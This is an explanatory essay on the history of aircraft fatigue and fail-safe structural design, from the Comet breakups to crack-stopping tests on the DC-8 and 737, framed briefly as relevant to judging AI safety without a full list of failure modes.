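# Fail-safe and damage-tolerant aircraft design after the Comet, and what it offers AI safety

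## How airframes crack, and what the Comet accidents showed

Fail-safe design and damage tolerance are two engineering approaches to keeping an aircraft safe when its metal structure cracks. Accidents shaped both. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners in scheduled service, broke up over the Mediterranean. In 1956 American regulators began to accept fail-safe design, under which an airframe must survive the failure of one of its parts, as an alternative to retiring parts at a fixed age. Fatal failures of supposedly fail-safe aircraft in 1976 and 1977 led to a 1978 rule based on damage tolerance, under which manufacturers assume that cracks exist and plan inspections to find them. *Historical Perspective of Fatigue Requirements* (2011), from the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes this sequence. The history is also relevant to artificial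 intelligence (AI) because developers have to judge whether a system is safe without a full list of the ways it can fail.

### Fatigue and stress concentration

Fatigue is cracking under repeated loads, each too small to break the part by itself. Tiny cracks form, lengthen a little with each load, and may eventually break the part. Engineers knew about fatigue long before the Comet. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* dates the first article on the subject to 1837 and mentions fatigue failures on French and British railways in the 1840s. But engineers lacked a reliable way to calculate or test how long a given structure would last.

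The most important load on a pressurised cabin comes once per flight. As the aircraft climbs, the air inside pushes the skin outwards, and the push goes away as it descends. Engineers call one flight, with its cabin pressurisation and other loads from gusts, take-off and landing, a flight cycle. The Comet's working pressure difference was 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi), about 50% higher than other airliners used, and it put more than half a ton of load on every square foot of skin.

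Stress is load divided by the area of metal that carries it. In a thin cylinder under pressure, the stress around the circumference is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the skin thickness. The Comet's fuselage was 10 feet 3 inches across, and its skin along the window line was 0.036 inch thick, so the stress at cabin pressure was about 14,000 psi, ignoring the support of the frames (the hoops inside the skin) and the stringers (the lengthwise stiffeners). The alloy broke at about 65,000 psi, so the margin looks ample.

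But a skin with windows does not carry its load evenly. As the FAA explains in *Boeing 707-300*, stress is higher at the edges of a hole than in the metal further away, an effect called stress concentration. The load that the missing metal would have carried has to go round the hole. At a small round hole in a wide sheet, the peak stress is about three times the average, and a cut-out with tight corners can raise it as much or more. After the accidents, investigators fixed strain gauges beside the Comet's windows and estimated that the stress at the edge of the skin near the corners was more than 40,000 psi.

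The Comet's fatigue cracks depended on the rivet holes around its windows as well as on the square window shape that popular accounts blame. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes a test in which another Comet fuselage, G-ALYR, went through 11,319 pressure cycles and developed fatigue cracks at sixteen corners of its windows and escape hatches. Every crack began at a rivet hole and none at the edge of the opening, although the stress was about twice as high at the edge. The paper attributes this to stress concentrations multiplying. The window had already raised the stress to about 20,000 psi at the outer row of rivets, which held the reinforcement round the window. A sharp-edged hole could raise it perhaps threefold again, and some rubbing between the parts made things worse. Cracks still started at rivet holes in fatigue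 tests of the later Comet 2, which had rounded windows, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft*.

### How long a crack can get

Limit load is the highest load that engineers expect a structure to experience in service, and residual strength is the load it can still carry once damaged. An intact airframe can carry more than limit load, but a growing crack reduces its strength. When residual strength falls to the load of an ordinary flight, the structure breaks, even in good weather with the crew flying normally.

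Fracture mechanics, the theory of cracked solids, puts numbers on this. For a crack running straight through a wide, flat sheet, with the sheet pulled at right angles to the crack, the basic equation is

K = σ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress in the sheet well away from the crack and a is half the crack's length. K is the stress intensity, a measure of how hard the load is driving the crack tip. A given sheet has a value of K at which a crack stops creeping and runs fast. Call that value K_c, the sheet's toughness. Putting K_c into the equation and solving for a gives the critical crack size:

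a = (1/π)(K_c/σ)²

Suppose a sheet has a toughness of 60, in units of a thousand psi times the square root of an inch (a round figure, for illustration only), and is under a stress of 15,000 psi. The ratio K_c/σ is 4, and squaring it and dividing by π gives a, half the critical crack length, as 5.1 inches. The sheet can therefore hold a crack about 10 inches long before it breaks. Doubling the stress to 30,000 psi reduces a to 1.3 inches and the critical crack length to about 2.5 inches, a quarter of its previous value.

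The equation also gives the residual strength for a given crack length. A sheet of this kind with a 10-inch crack fails at 15,000 psi, however strong it was before it cracked.

Fatigue growth also depends on K. Each flight cycle takes K from near zero to its peak and back, and the bigger the swing, the further the crack advances. Since K rises with crack length, growth speeds up. In the tests on G-ALYR, cracks at first lengthened by about an inch in 500 cycles. By the end, the crack at the third window on the port side was growing by a tenth of an inch per cycle, some fifty times as fast. Observers first saw that crack at 5,248 cycles, when it was a fifth of an inch long, and 794 cycles later it was about to run. Atkinson and colleagues concluded that about 90 per cent of the life was gone by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, and they were inspecting bare metal in places where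 they expected cracks.

The flat-sheet equation is only a first approximation for an aircraft cabin, since internal pressure also pushes outwards on the skin beside a crack. Atkinson and colleagues judged flat-sheet tests unrealistic because they leave out this effect. Designers use corrected versions of the equation, which keep its dependence on stress and crack length.

### The Comet accidents

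De Havilland did more testing than the rules required. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) records that the company designed the cabin for two and a half times its working pressure, where the rules required twice, and tested it to twice, where the rules required one and a third. Its engineers and the Air Registration Board, which set British requirements, believed that a cabin undamaged by such a test would not fail by fatigue in service. In 1953, when draft rules began to call for repeated loading, the engineers took a 26-foot nose section that had already been through the pressure tests and subjected it to further pressure cycles. The skin failed by fatigue at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles. The company was aiming for 10,000 flights, so it considered this a comfortable margin.

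On 10 January 1954 Comet G-ALYP, the aircraft that had opened the jet service in 1952, broke up near Elba while climbing out of Rome, killing all 35 people on board. It had made 1,286 pressurised flights (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010, *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety*). The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet services, and a committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator reviewed the possible causes. It considered fatigue mainly in the wing, because the 18,000 test cycles seemed to have ruled it out in the cabin, and it concluded that fire was the most likely cause. The chairman of the Air Registration Board wrote that the modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested as a likely cause of the disaster". Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples after 903 pressurised flights, killing 21 people.

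The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, the government's aeronautical laboratory, then tested a whole aircraft, G-ALYU, which had made 1,230 pressurised flights in airline service. Its engineers put the aircraft in a tank, filled both the cabin and the tank with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to simulate each flight. Jacks bent the wings to simulate gusts. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin full of it splits mildly and can be repaired. A cabin full of air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. After a total of 3,057 real and simulated flights, the cabin split from the corner of an escape hatch. Algae stains showed that the crack had been open for several simulated flights before the cabin split.

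Even that figure overstated the fuselage's life, because the tank test left out engine vibration and other small loads. P. B. Walker, the head of Farnborough's structures department, thought that 3,060 cycles in the tank might equal about 2,500 flights. When a lawyer asked him what safe life he would allow a Comet fuselage on this evidence, he replied, "I shouldn't have thought it was worth flying at all," the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Comet Inquiry* (1954).

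Meanwhile an Italian fishing boat had brought up a piece of G-ALYP's cabin roof containing two small windows for the direction-finding aerials. Experts found fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near the corner of one window, and the court concluded that the cabin had probably begun to fail there. The Naples wreck lay too deep to salvage. The court could say only that the cause of that accident was possibly the same, as the minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955), though later writers usually treat the two accidents as one case.

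The Comet nose section lasted 18,000 cycles, while the cabin of the Naples aircraft lasted 903. The FAA, in *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, attributes the difference to the order of the tests. The nose section had earlier been pressurized to twice working pressure, which stretched the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue (engineers call this cold-working). This never happened to a Comet in service. Tiffany and colleagues also cite manufacturing defects, which can make the lives of similar structures differ enormously when the metal has low toughness. The court's advisers expected lives to vary by at least nine to one at such high stresses, even among structures built to the same drawings. These explanations are compatible, but nine to one is well short of the twenty to one between these two cabins. British regulators evidently took cold-working seriously, because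 from 1956 their rules required fatigue tests on a cabin that had not already been through strength tests.

The stretching also explains why the cabin survived the strength test. If the stress at the window edge was about 43,000 psi in normal flight, doubling the pressure should have raised it to 86,000 psi, well beyond what the alloy could bear. The court's advisers pointed out that a ductile metal yields at the most stressed spot and the surrounding metal takes up the load. This protects the structure against a single heavy load, but much less against thousands of ordinary ones. De Havilland's estimate of 28,000 psi near the corners was an average over two or three inches of skin, and the advisers did not think it inconsistent with the higher figure. But fatigue starts at a point, which could not be identified from an average.

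### Nothing to stop the crack

An aircraft with a short fatigue life can still survive a crack. If the crack stops after a foot or two, the cabin loses pressure but the pilot can descend and land. Nothing in the Comet's skin would reliably stop a crack. The frames were 21 inches apart, and in most of the cabin they were bolted to the stringers rather than attached directly to the skin, so a crack in the skin could pass a frame without transferring much load to it. Atkinson and colleagues found that a frame with this ordinary bolted attachment had no influence on crack growth.

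In the centre section, where rivets did join skin to frame, the results were better but not dependable. Cracks slowed when they passed between two rivets and stopped for a time when they ran into a rivet hole, in one case for more than 1,800 cycles, before growing again. One crack went critical at 2.75 inches, while others reached about 7 inches. After that there was very little warning. At one window a 7.1-inch crack became a split about 12 feet long in a single pressure cycle, and at another the split ran to about 15 feet. In one case only a patch that the testers had already fitted round a neighbouring window stopped the crack.

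Tiffany and colleagues also conclude from the wreckage and the first tank test that the cabin could not stop a running crack, because it had no crack-stopping straps and no frames tied firmly to the skin. Everyone aboard was therefore safe only as long as no crack in the cabin grew more than a few inches long, and the structure already had cracks in places its designers had not suspected.

Engineers have dealt with this problem in three ways, which the FAA labels safety by retirement, by design and by inspection. Under safe life, they retire a part at a set age, before they expect it to crack. Under fail-safe design, they build the structure to carry the required loads even after one member fails, until someone finds the failure. Under damage tolerance, they assume the structure already has cracks and show that inspection will find them before it becomes too weak.

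## Safe life: retiring parts before they crack

Safe life is the oldest of these approaches and the simplest to follow in service. The FAA's *Fatigue, Fail-Safe, and Damage Tolerance Evaluation of Metallic Structure* (2005), guidance for makers of small aeroplanes, defines a safe life as the number of flights, landings or flight hours during which fatigue cracking has a low probability of reducing a structure's strength below its design ultimate value. For most loads, that value is one and a half times limit load.

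### Setting the retirement age

To calculate a safe life, engineers first estimate how many gusts, manoeuvres, landings and pressurisations of each size a part will meet in a typical flight. They then need to know how many loads of each size the metal can take. Laboratories test small bars of the alloy, some smooth and some notched to imitate a hole or a corner, by repeatedly loading each one to a fixed stress until it cracks. Plotting the stress (S) against the number of cycles to failure (N) gives a stress-life curve, or S-N curve. A modest cut in stress usually increases the life greatly.

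Real flights mix loads of many sizes. Engineers combine them with Miner's rule, which treats fatigue as a budget. If the metal would last N cycles at a given stress, each cycle at that stress uses up 1/N of its life, and the part fails when the fractions add up to one:

n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + … = 1

Here n is the number of cycles the part has undergone at each stress, and N is the number it would survive at that stress alone.

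Suppose a part meets three kinds of load. Every flight brings one large cycle, from the ground to cruising height and back, at a stress the metal could survive 100,000 times. It also brings ten small gusts, at a stress the metal could survive a million times. One flight in twenty brings a severe gust, which the metal could survive 10,000 times. Per flight, these loads use up 0.00001, 0.00001 and 0.000005 of the part's life. The total is 0.000025, so the rule predicts failure after 40,000 flights. Severe gusts do a fifth of the damage but make up fewer than one in 200 of the loads.

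Miner's rule ignores the order in which loads arrive, although that order affects fatigue life. The early pressure tests on the Comet nose section probably lengthened its life, whereas the rule would count them as using some of it up. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998), its guidance for large transport aircraft, lets engineers trim the highest loads in a fatigue test so that those loads do not lengthen the specimen's life.

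Since the calculation is this rough, engineers check it on a real structure. They put a wing, a fuselage or a whole airframe in a rig and apply the expected loads, one simulated flight after another, until it fails or has lasted long enough. Tiffany and colleagues say that one of the main purposes of a full-scale test is to find high local stresses that the analysis missed.

Parts built to the same drawings fail at different ages under the same loads, so a single test cannot show how much their lives vary. *Development of a Scatter Factor Applicable to Aircraft Fatigue Life*, a 1966 paper that reviewed many laboratory tests, found that fatigue lives fit a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the life follows a bell curve. The spread of the logarithms was constant within certain limits, so designers can take it from past tests instead of breaking dozens of airframes to measure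 it.

Engineers divide the test life by a scatter factor to allow for variation in fatigue life between parts. For example, a test life of 40,000 flights and a factor of 4 give a retirement age of 10,000 flights. The base-10 logarithm of 4 is 0.60, so if log life is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the retirement age is three standard deviations below the mean, and about 0.13% of parts fail sooner.

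Even that small share matters across a fleet. If 500 aircraft each carry one such part to retirement, the chance that at least one part fails early is nearly a half. The share also depends heavily on the spread, and a standard deviation of 0.3 would raise it to about 2.2%. The calculation treats the tested part as exactly typical, but it may have been better than average. If the tested part and the part in service are both random picks from the same production line, then with the original spread, the chance that the part in service fails before a quarter of the tested part's life is about 1.7%.

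The FAA starts from a factor of 3 for a single test specimen and expects the manufacturer to adjust it for material scatter (a 99% probability of survival at 95% confidence), the severity of the test loads and the number of specimens. The manufacturer may use this starting value only if experience with similar parts has shown how they carry load and fail, its quality system controls the scatter in fatigue properties, and the specimen represents the production part. Otherwise, it must propose and justify its own factor of at least 3.

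This arithmetic concerns variation among parts of the same kind. The 0.13% holds only if every part in the fleet resembles the one tested, with holes drilled as cleanly and no deeper scratches. Safe-life engineers in the 1950s and 1960s called this assuming a flaw-free structure.

### Parts that suit the method

Landing gear is the usual example of a part that engineers should retire by age. It has to fold into a small space, so manufacturers make it from very strong steel and load it heavily. With the same toughness of 60 as before and a stress of 150,000 psi (again a round figure for illustration), the equation for critical crack size gives a length of about a tenth of an inch. An inspector would have to find a crack well before it reached that length, on a part with many joints and hidden surfaces. There is no room for a second leg to take over if the first breaks.

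Inspection may also fail to protect many helicopter parts, because their loads cycle so often. A main rotor turns roughly five times a second, and the load on each blade rises and falls with every turn. That is about 18,000 cycles an hour, more than the 10,000 flights de Havilland wanted from a Comet in its lifetime. Once a crack starts to grow under such loads, it may become critical within a few flights, too soon for any practical inspection schedule. For such parts, the best plan may be to prevent cracks by keeping stress low and replacing the parts early.

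Safe life also simplifies maintenance, because operators only have to count flights or hours and nobody has to find a crack. But it is wasteful, and in the worked example a typical part is scrapped after a quarter of its life. Operators can recover some of the unused life, because the FAA accepts longer lives when recorded loads are milder than the designers assumed, or when further tests, including tests on retired parts, support an extension.

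American rules reflect this case. For large transport aircraft, the FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) permits safe life only where the manufacturer establishes that damage tolerance is impractical. The accompanying guidance gives landing gear and its attachments as a typical exception. In 2005 the maker of a small metal aeroplane in the normal, utility or acrobatic category could still choose freely among safe life, fail-safe design and damage tolerance for the wing, tail and pressurised cabin.

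Safe-life parts have a mixed record. High-strength steels can crack from stress and corrosion together, even in fairly mild surroundings. Manufacturers coat them and blast their surfaces with small shot to leave the outer layer in compression, but Tiffany and colleagues still report numerous failures. Landing gear has mostly broken while aircraft were taxiing or turning on the ground, where a failure rarely kills anyone, though a few helicopter failures were catastrophic. Safe-life landing gear therefore has a good record partly because it tends to break on the ground, which makes that record weaker evidence that the calculated lives are right.

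### The B-47 and the 1958 programme

The US Air Force adopted safe life after losing aircraft designed without a fatigue life. *The History of the Aircraft Structural Integrity Program* (Negaard, 1980) describes the method American designers still used in 1954 as almost identical to the Wright brothers' in 1903. The designers estimated the highest loads, multiplied them by a factor of safety and loaded a test structure to show that it could bear the result.

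The Boeing B-47, a six-engined jet bomber, entered service on this basis. The Air Force accepted the structure after a static test in 1950 and a survey of flight loads that ended in 1954. The test showed that the airframe could carry at least 150% of its limit load. But the Air Force had specified no service life, so it did not consider how many hours each aircraft would fly. It still expected to keep the B-47 until 1965, and by 1957 three manufacturers had built 2,041 of them.

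The aircraft then grew heavier, from 125,000 pounds for the prototype to 206,700 for the B-47E. Late in 1957 crews began flying extensively at low level, where the air is rougher, and practising abrupt pull-ups to release nuclear weapons. Negaard writes that laboratory scientists knew these changes would shorten the aircraft's life, but could not tell whether the danger point was 500 hours or 2,000.

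On 13 March 1958 two B-47s broke up in the air, one over Florida after 2,077 flight hours and one over Oklahoma after 2,419. Three more had broken up by 15 April, one of them after only 1,129 hours. Tiffany and colleagues attribute four of the five losses to fatigue and say the fifth probably came from overload in a pull-up.

The Air Force restricted how crews flew the bomber, and by January 1959 engineers had inspected and reworked all 1,622 aircraft in the programme at least once, at a cost of $62 million. Meanwhile, Boeing, Douglas and the government's aeronautical research laboratory at Langley each tested a B-47 under repeated loading. The lower wing failed in all three, according to the Air Force design handbook that AFGROW publishes. Engineers repaired the wings and continued the tests until major cracks appeared in the fuselages. With further modifications, the B-47 flew until the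 mid-1960s without another loss to fatigue.

General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's Vice Chief of Staff, ordered a permanent programme, the Aircraft Structural Integrity Program, in November 1958. It required manufacturers to calculate a safe life from stress-life curves and Miner's rule, with a scatter factor of 4, and to test a full-scale airframe to four times its design life. The Air Force would record loads in flight to check whether crews were using the aircraft as its designers had assumed. The programme did not specifically require fail-safe design, because officials believed the extra weight was unacceptable in combat aircraft.

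Nobody had set a safe life for the B-47, so its losses are poor evidence against the method. They do give good reason not to fly without a fatigue limit. The programme corrected the main mistakes, and the record of tested aircraft in the following years was a fairer trial of safe life.

### Long tests and early failures

The programme did not stop fatigue from destroying military aircraft in the 1960s and early 1970s. Tiffany and colleagues describe three aircraft types that passed long tests and then cracked early in service.

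| Aircraft | Hours in fatigue test | Hours at failure in service | Where the crack began |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-5 fighter | 16,000, without failure | 1,900 | Tool mark in the lower wing |
| KC-135 tanker | 55,000, without failure | 1,800 to 17,000 (28 cases) | Poorly made fastener holes |
| F-111 strike aircraft | 40,000 | 105 | Forging flaw in a wing fitting |

The F-5 broke up in 1970. Its lower wing skin was a single piece of metal 0.42 inch thick, and a tool had gouged it at a tight curve beside an opening, where the stress was already high. The crack that grew from the gouge was about a fifth of an inch long when the wing failed. Later inspections did not prevent further wing losses in the mid-1970s, and a redesigned wing with lower stresses and a tougher alloy eventually fixed the problem.

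The KC-135's trouble began with an attempt to save weight. The aircraft shared its origins with the Boeing 707, but Boeing and the Air Force chose a stronger alloy for its lower wing, which saved about 600 pounds. They did not know in the early 1950s that this alloy was much less tough, so that much smaller cracks would run in it. Between 1966 and 1977 cracks in the wings ran suddenly on 28 occasions, starting at badly made fastener holes. In one wing the crack became critical while it was still out of sight beneath the head of a fastener. (An appendix to the same study gives the test as 43,200 hours, which is still 24 times the earliest failure.)

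The F-111 that crashed on 22 December 1969 was nearly new. It was pulling up from a practice bombing run in Nevada at 4 g, well within its limit of 7.33 g, when the steel pivot fitting of its left wing broke. Both crew members died. The broken surface showed a dark crescent, a defect from forging, and beside it a narrow lighter band where fatigue had extended the defect during 105 hours of flying. The F-111 test eventually reached 40,000 hours, ten times the design life.

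Ordinary scatter cannot explain a gap this large. With the standard deviation of 0.2 from the worked example, a part that fails at 105 hours when the test lasted 40,000 is almost 13 standard deviations below the middle. Raising the scatter factor would not have been practical, because retiring that fitting in time would have required a factor of more than 380, and the Air Force would have had to scrap every sound F-111 after about 100 hours.

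The fitting belonged to a different population from the one that the test had sampled. A sound part spends most of its life forming a crack and growing it while it is tiny. A part with a flaw starts near the end of that process. As a rough illustration, suppose that a crack's growth per cycle is proportional to the square of its length, and that the part breaks when the crack is 0.2 inch long. The number of cycles needed to get there from a starting length a is then proportional to

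1/a − 1/0.2

A crack that starts at a thousandth of an inch gives 995, and one that starts at a fiftieth of an inch gives 45. With the same metal and the same loads, the flawed part lasts less than a twentieth as long. A long test of the sound part measures the early crack growth that the flawed part skips.

Testing more airframes does not solve the problem at any reasonable cost. If one airframe in 500 leaves the factory with a serious flaw, a single test airframe has a 0.2% chance of being flawed. To have a 95% chance of testing at least one flawed airframe, the manufacturer would have to test about 1,500, roughly three-quarters of the number of B-47s ever built.

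Flaws were common, which weakens the defence of safe life that these were failures of manufacturing and that better quality control would have made the assumption of sound parts true. The FAA's conditions for using its basic scatter factor depend on the same idea about quality control. Tiffany and colleagues cite an Air Force study of twelve fleets in the late 1960s, which found that more than 56% of fatigue cracks had started at defects in the material or its manufacture. Possible defects included burrs, misplaced holes, scratches, grinding burns and laps in forgings, and the Air Force concluded that it could not predict them all.

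The reply is also weakest for the parts that most need safe life. A heavily loaded part made of high-strength steel can break from a tiny crack, which makes inspection in service impractical. For the same reason, a small manufacturing flaw can use up most of the part's life before its first flight, as happened with the F-111's steel fitting. Retiring landing gear by age is a reasonable choice when nothing else will work, but its safety depends at least as much on the factory catching bad parts as on the retirement age.

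After the F-111 crash, the Air Force stopped basing fatigue design on safe life and began to assume that critical parts contained a flaw from the start. Before then, 14 of the KC-135's 28 cracks had broken a wing panel completely, but no aircraft was lost, because the rest of the wing carried the load until ground crews noticed the leaking fuel.

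## Fail-safe design: surviving the failure of one part

The KC-135 could lose a wing panel and keep flying because other parts of the structure could carry that panel's load. In fail-safe design, engineers deliberately provide these alternative load paths. They do not have to predict when a part will break, so a bad prediction like the one for the F-111's wing fitting matters much less.

Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed, the largest American airliner makers, chose fail-safe design in the early 1950s, before American rules mentioned it. Tiffany and colleagues credit its spread mainly to the Comet accidents and partly to an earlier crash. On 29 August 1948 a Martin 202, a twin-engined propeller airliner, lost its left wing in a thunderstorm near Winona, Minnesota, and all 37 people on board died. The aircraft had flown only 1,321 hours. A fatigue crack had grown through the lower chord of the front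 spar, the heavy strip along the bottom of a beam that runs along the wing. The design had no second member to take over the chord's load. Inspectors soon found a broken lower chord in another Martin 202 and cracks in three more.

### The 1956 rule

On 7 February 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which wrote American airworthiness rules at the time, adopted a new section on fatigue, 4b.270, in *Airplane Airworthiness* (1956). The section let manufacturers show either that the structure would withstand the repeated loads expected in service, which is the reasoning behind safe life, or that it was fail-safe.

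A manufacturer that chose the second option had to assume that fatigue had broken a single principal structural element (a part whose failure could be catastrophic), either completely or partly in an obvious way. It then had to show, by analysis or tests, that the aircraft would probably not break up or bend so far out of shape that it became hard to fly. The remaining structure also had to carry a specified load, which the U.S. Air Force's *Revised Damage Tolerance Requirements and Determination of Fail-Safety Life Limits* (2011) gives as 80% of limit load multiplied by a dynamic factor of 1.15.

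An airliner's limit load in a pull-up is 2.5 times its weight. For a damaged aircraft at cruising speed, the FAA's first version of the same requirement set the load at 2.0 times its weight, which is 80% of the limit load, and also set reduced gust loads. For a pressurised cabin, the 1956 rule used normal operating pressure combined with the air pressures expected on the outside.

The factor of 1.15 allows for the shock when a member snaps. According to AFGROW's *Fail-Safe Structure at Time of Load Path Failure*, the remaining structure must withstand at least the load that broke the member, plus an increment for the dynamic effect of the break. In a simple model without damping, suppose the broken member carried a fraction f of the total load. The surviving members carry 1 − f before the break and eventually settle at 1. Because they pick up the extra load suddenly, they stretch past their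 new resting position by as much as they moved to reach it, and their load peaks at 1 + f. In this model, a factor of 1.15 covers the sudden loss of a member that carried 15% of the load. Manufacturers could leave the factor out if they accounted for the shock another way.

Multiplying 80% by 1.15 gives 92% of limit load. Since an intact airframe has to carry 150%, the rule allowed a damaged one to be almost 40% weaker. This was reasonable only if the aircraft did not fly for long in that condition. Suppose one flight in 50,000 meets a load big enough to destroy the weakened structure. If ground crews find the broken part within 100 flights, the chance of meeting such a load first is 0.2%. If they take 5,000 flights, the chance is nearly 10%, and by then cracks elsewhere have had time to grow.

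According to the FAA's *Discussion of the Differences Between Fail-Safe and Damage Tolerant Philosophies*, a fail-safe structure was one that could survive the complete failure of an element or the obvious partial failure of a large panel. Regulators assumed that a general inspection of the area would reveal damage that large and that the operator would repair it very soon.

### Several load paths

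The simplest fail-safe structure has several members side by side, so that when one breaks, the others take its load. Engineers call each member, or chain of members, a load path.

Suppose the lower surface of a wing consists of equal planks running from root to tip, and together they can just carry the required 150% of limit load. If there are five planks and one breaks, the other four can carry 120%. With three planks, the remaining two can carry 100%, still above the 92% required after a break. With two planks, the remaining one can carry only 75%, so the designer would have to make each about 23% stronger than an intact wing needs. In this example, three or more planks need no extra strength or weight to provide redundancy, but the joints between them and the reinforcement where the load moves across add weight.

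In real structures, the members next to a break take most of the extra load. The designer therefore has to assume that each member fails in turn and calculate the new load on its neighbours. Losing a member also makes the structure more flexible, which can cause flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear a wing or tail apart. The U.S. Air Force requires damaged structure to remain free of flutter until it is repaired.

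Two members are also not separate load paths if one flaw can crack both. In the U.S. Air Force's example, a badly drilled fastener hole passes through a member and its neighbour. Cracks can start from the hole in both at once, so when the first member breaks, the second may already be too weak to take over the first one's load. The Air Force treats such a structure as if it had a single load path.

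Some parts cannot be duplicated. One FAA example of single load path structure is a single lug or link with no feature in its shape that would contain damage. Most combat aircraft have many such parts.

### Stopping a running crack

Fuselage skin is harder to divide into separate members because it also has to keep the air in. Designers instead accept that a crack may run through the skin and try to stop it before it gets too long, which is called crack arrest. They rivet or bond thin metal strips, called tear straps or crack stoppers, to the skin across the path a crack would take, and attach the frames directly to the skin.

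The Douglas DC-8, which was in development when the Comets crashed, shows what these features have to achieve. Tiffany and colleagues give the fuselage radius as 73.5 inches, the skin thickness as 0.05 inch, the distance between frames as 20 inches and the pressure in one test as 9.27 psi. The formula applied earlier to the Comet gives the hoop stress, which pulls the skin around the circumference and opens lengthwise cracks:

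σ = 9.27 × 73.5 / 0.05 ≈ 13,600 psi

The Comet's average stress was about 14,000 psi, so a lower average stress does not explain why a DC-8 could survive a crack that would have destroyed a Comet.

With the illustrative toughness of 60 used earlier, the critical crack size in a flat sheet at 13,600 psi is about 12 inches. Suppose a lengthwise crack starts midway between two frames. While it is short, the frames are too far away to affect it, and K rises with its length as it would in a flat sheet. At about 12 inches, K reaches 60 and the crack starts to run, with each tip about four inches from a frame.

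As a crack opens, the skin on either side of it moves apart. A strap ahead of the tip resists this movement, because it is unbroken and the rivets hold it to the skin. The rivets pass load from the skin into the strap, which leaves less load pulling on the crack tip. Engineers put this into the equation with a correction factor, β:

K = βσ√(πa)

β is close to 1 in the middle of a bay (the stretch of skin between two frames) and drops well below that near a strap. As the crack approaches the strap, its growing length tends to raise K, but β falls fast enough to bring K down. If K drops below the level needed to keep the crack running, the crack stops near the strap. It may also run into a rivet hole there, which blunts the tip.

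The strap now carries the load that the skin has shed. If the strap breaks, or its rivets stretch or shear, K rises again and the crack runs into the next bay. A frame attached to the skin takes load in the same way. The Comet's frames could take little load from the skin because in most of the cabin they were attached only to the stringers.

American manufacturers came to design for a worse case, in which the crack lies across a frame that has also broken. The broken frame sheds its load into the skin beside it, which pushes β above 1 while the crack is short. Each tip then has to cross a full 20-inch bay before it reaches a sound frame, so a crack that stops there is about 40 inches long. A crack of that length in a flat sheet at 13,600 psi would have a K of about 108. The straps and frames have to cut K by 44% to bring it down to 60, and by more once the designer allows for the pressure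 pushing the edges of the crack outwards.

The straps that do this can be light. One Douglas DC-10 test panel had titanium crack stoppers 3.25 inches wide and 0.016 inch thick, and skin 0.063 inch thick. If the frames were 20 inches apart, as on the DC-8, each strap added about 0.05 square inch to the 1.26 square inches of skin resisting the hoop stress, or about 4%. Straps work because they put strong, uncracked metal where the crack has to pass.

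Sometimes the crack turns instead of stopping. Pressure also stretches the fuselage lengthwise, but in a closed cylinder this stress is half the hoop stress, or about 6,800 psi in the DC-8, so a crack that turns to run around the circumference has much less stress driving it. As it turns, the skin beside it can fold outwards like a flap. Air escapes through the opening and the pressure falls, which removes the load driving the crack, and the fuselage stays in one piece.

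### Cutting open pressurised fuselages

In the 1950s fracture mechanics was still immature and engineers could not calculate all this reliably, so manufacturers cut open pressurised structures to see whether the cracks would stop. Tiffany and colleagues include a history of these tests by Charles Tiffany and Thomas Swift, a Douglas engineer who later joined the FAA.

Boeing ran about 30 tests for the 707. Its engineers built sections of fuselage, pressurized them and dropped a guillotine blade through the skin. They kept changing the structure until it stopped the cracks from spreading. Several cracks grew longer than two frame bays before they stopped, and the longest measured 43.6 inches.

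These tests cut the skin, but for the 737 Boeing used a two-bladed guillotine that also cut the central frame. In one test, at about 1.16 times normal pressure, the crack reached 40 inches, turned, and let the skin flap open. Boeing repeated the result several times at up to 1.22 times normal pressure, somewhat above the rule's dynamic factor of 1.15.

For the DC-8, Douglas ran more than 30 tests on large curved panels, then tested a complete fuselage under pressure, loaded to simulate the weight of its contents. A gun powered by compressed nitrogen drove a 15-inch-wide blade into the fuselage at six places. By the flat-sheet estimate above, a 15-inch cut was long enough to run. In the fifth test the blade cut through the skin, a frame and a stringer. The crack started to turn just before it reached the next frames, then ran around the circumference about halfway between two stringers. The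 skin flapped outwards across two bays, and the fuselage lost pressure without breaking up.

Douglas combined tests with calculation for the DC-10 in the mid to late 1960s. It certified the whole fuselage to survive a two-bay lengthwise crack with the central frame and its strap broken, and a two-bay circumferential crack with the central stringer broken. Engineers repeatedly pressurised large curved panels while applying external loads, damaged them, and then raised the pressure above normal to measure their remaining strength. Boeing carried out similar large-damage tests for the 747, 757, 767 and 777.

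The tests are good evidence that straps and frames can stop a long crack, because the engineers cut real structures under realistic or higher pressures and saw the cracks stop. But the tests covered only a few places on each fuselage and used nearly new metal. Later experiments showed that a row of small fatigue cracks ahead of a long crack's tip can prevent the skin from stopping it.

### Damage from any cause

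Tiffany, Swift and Jack McGuire, a former head of structures at Boeing's airliner division, make the strongest defence of fail-safe design. Their main argument is that the method does not depend on knowing why a part will break. Engineers who set a safe life need to know where fatigue will begin and how fast it will progress. To make a structure fail-safe, they remove a part, either in calculations or by cutting it, and check whether the remaining structure can carry the load. The result is the same whether the part failed because of fatigue, corrosion, a mechanic's mistake or being hit by a piece of an engine.

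Aircraft face damage that no fatigue calculation covers. When a turbine or fan breaks up, for example, its fragments can pierce the engine casing and hit the fuselage or wing. Tiffany and colleagues cite a study that found about 500 such failures in American commercial aviation between 1963 and 1989. Few destroyed an aircraft, which Tiffany and colleagues attribute directly to the manufacturers' decision to build fail-safe structures and to the rule that followed.

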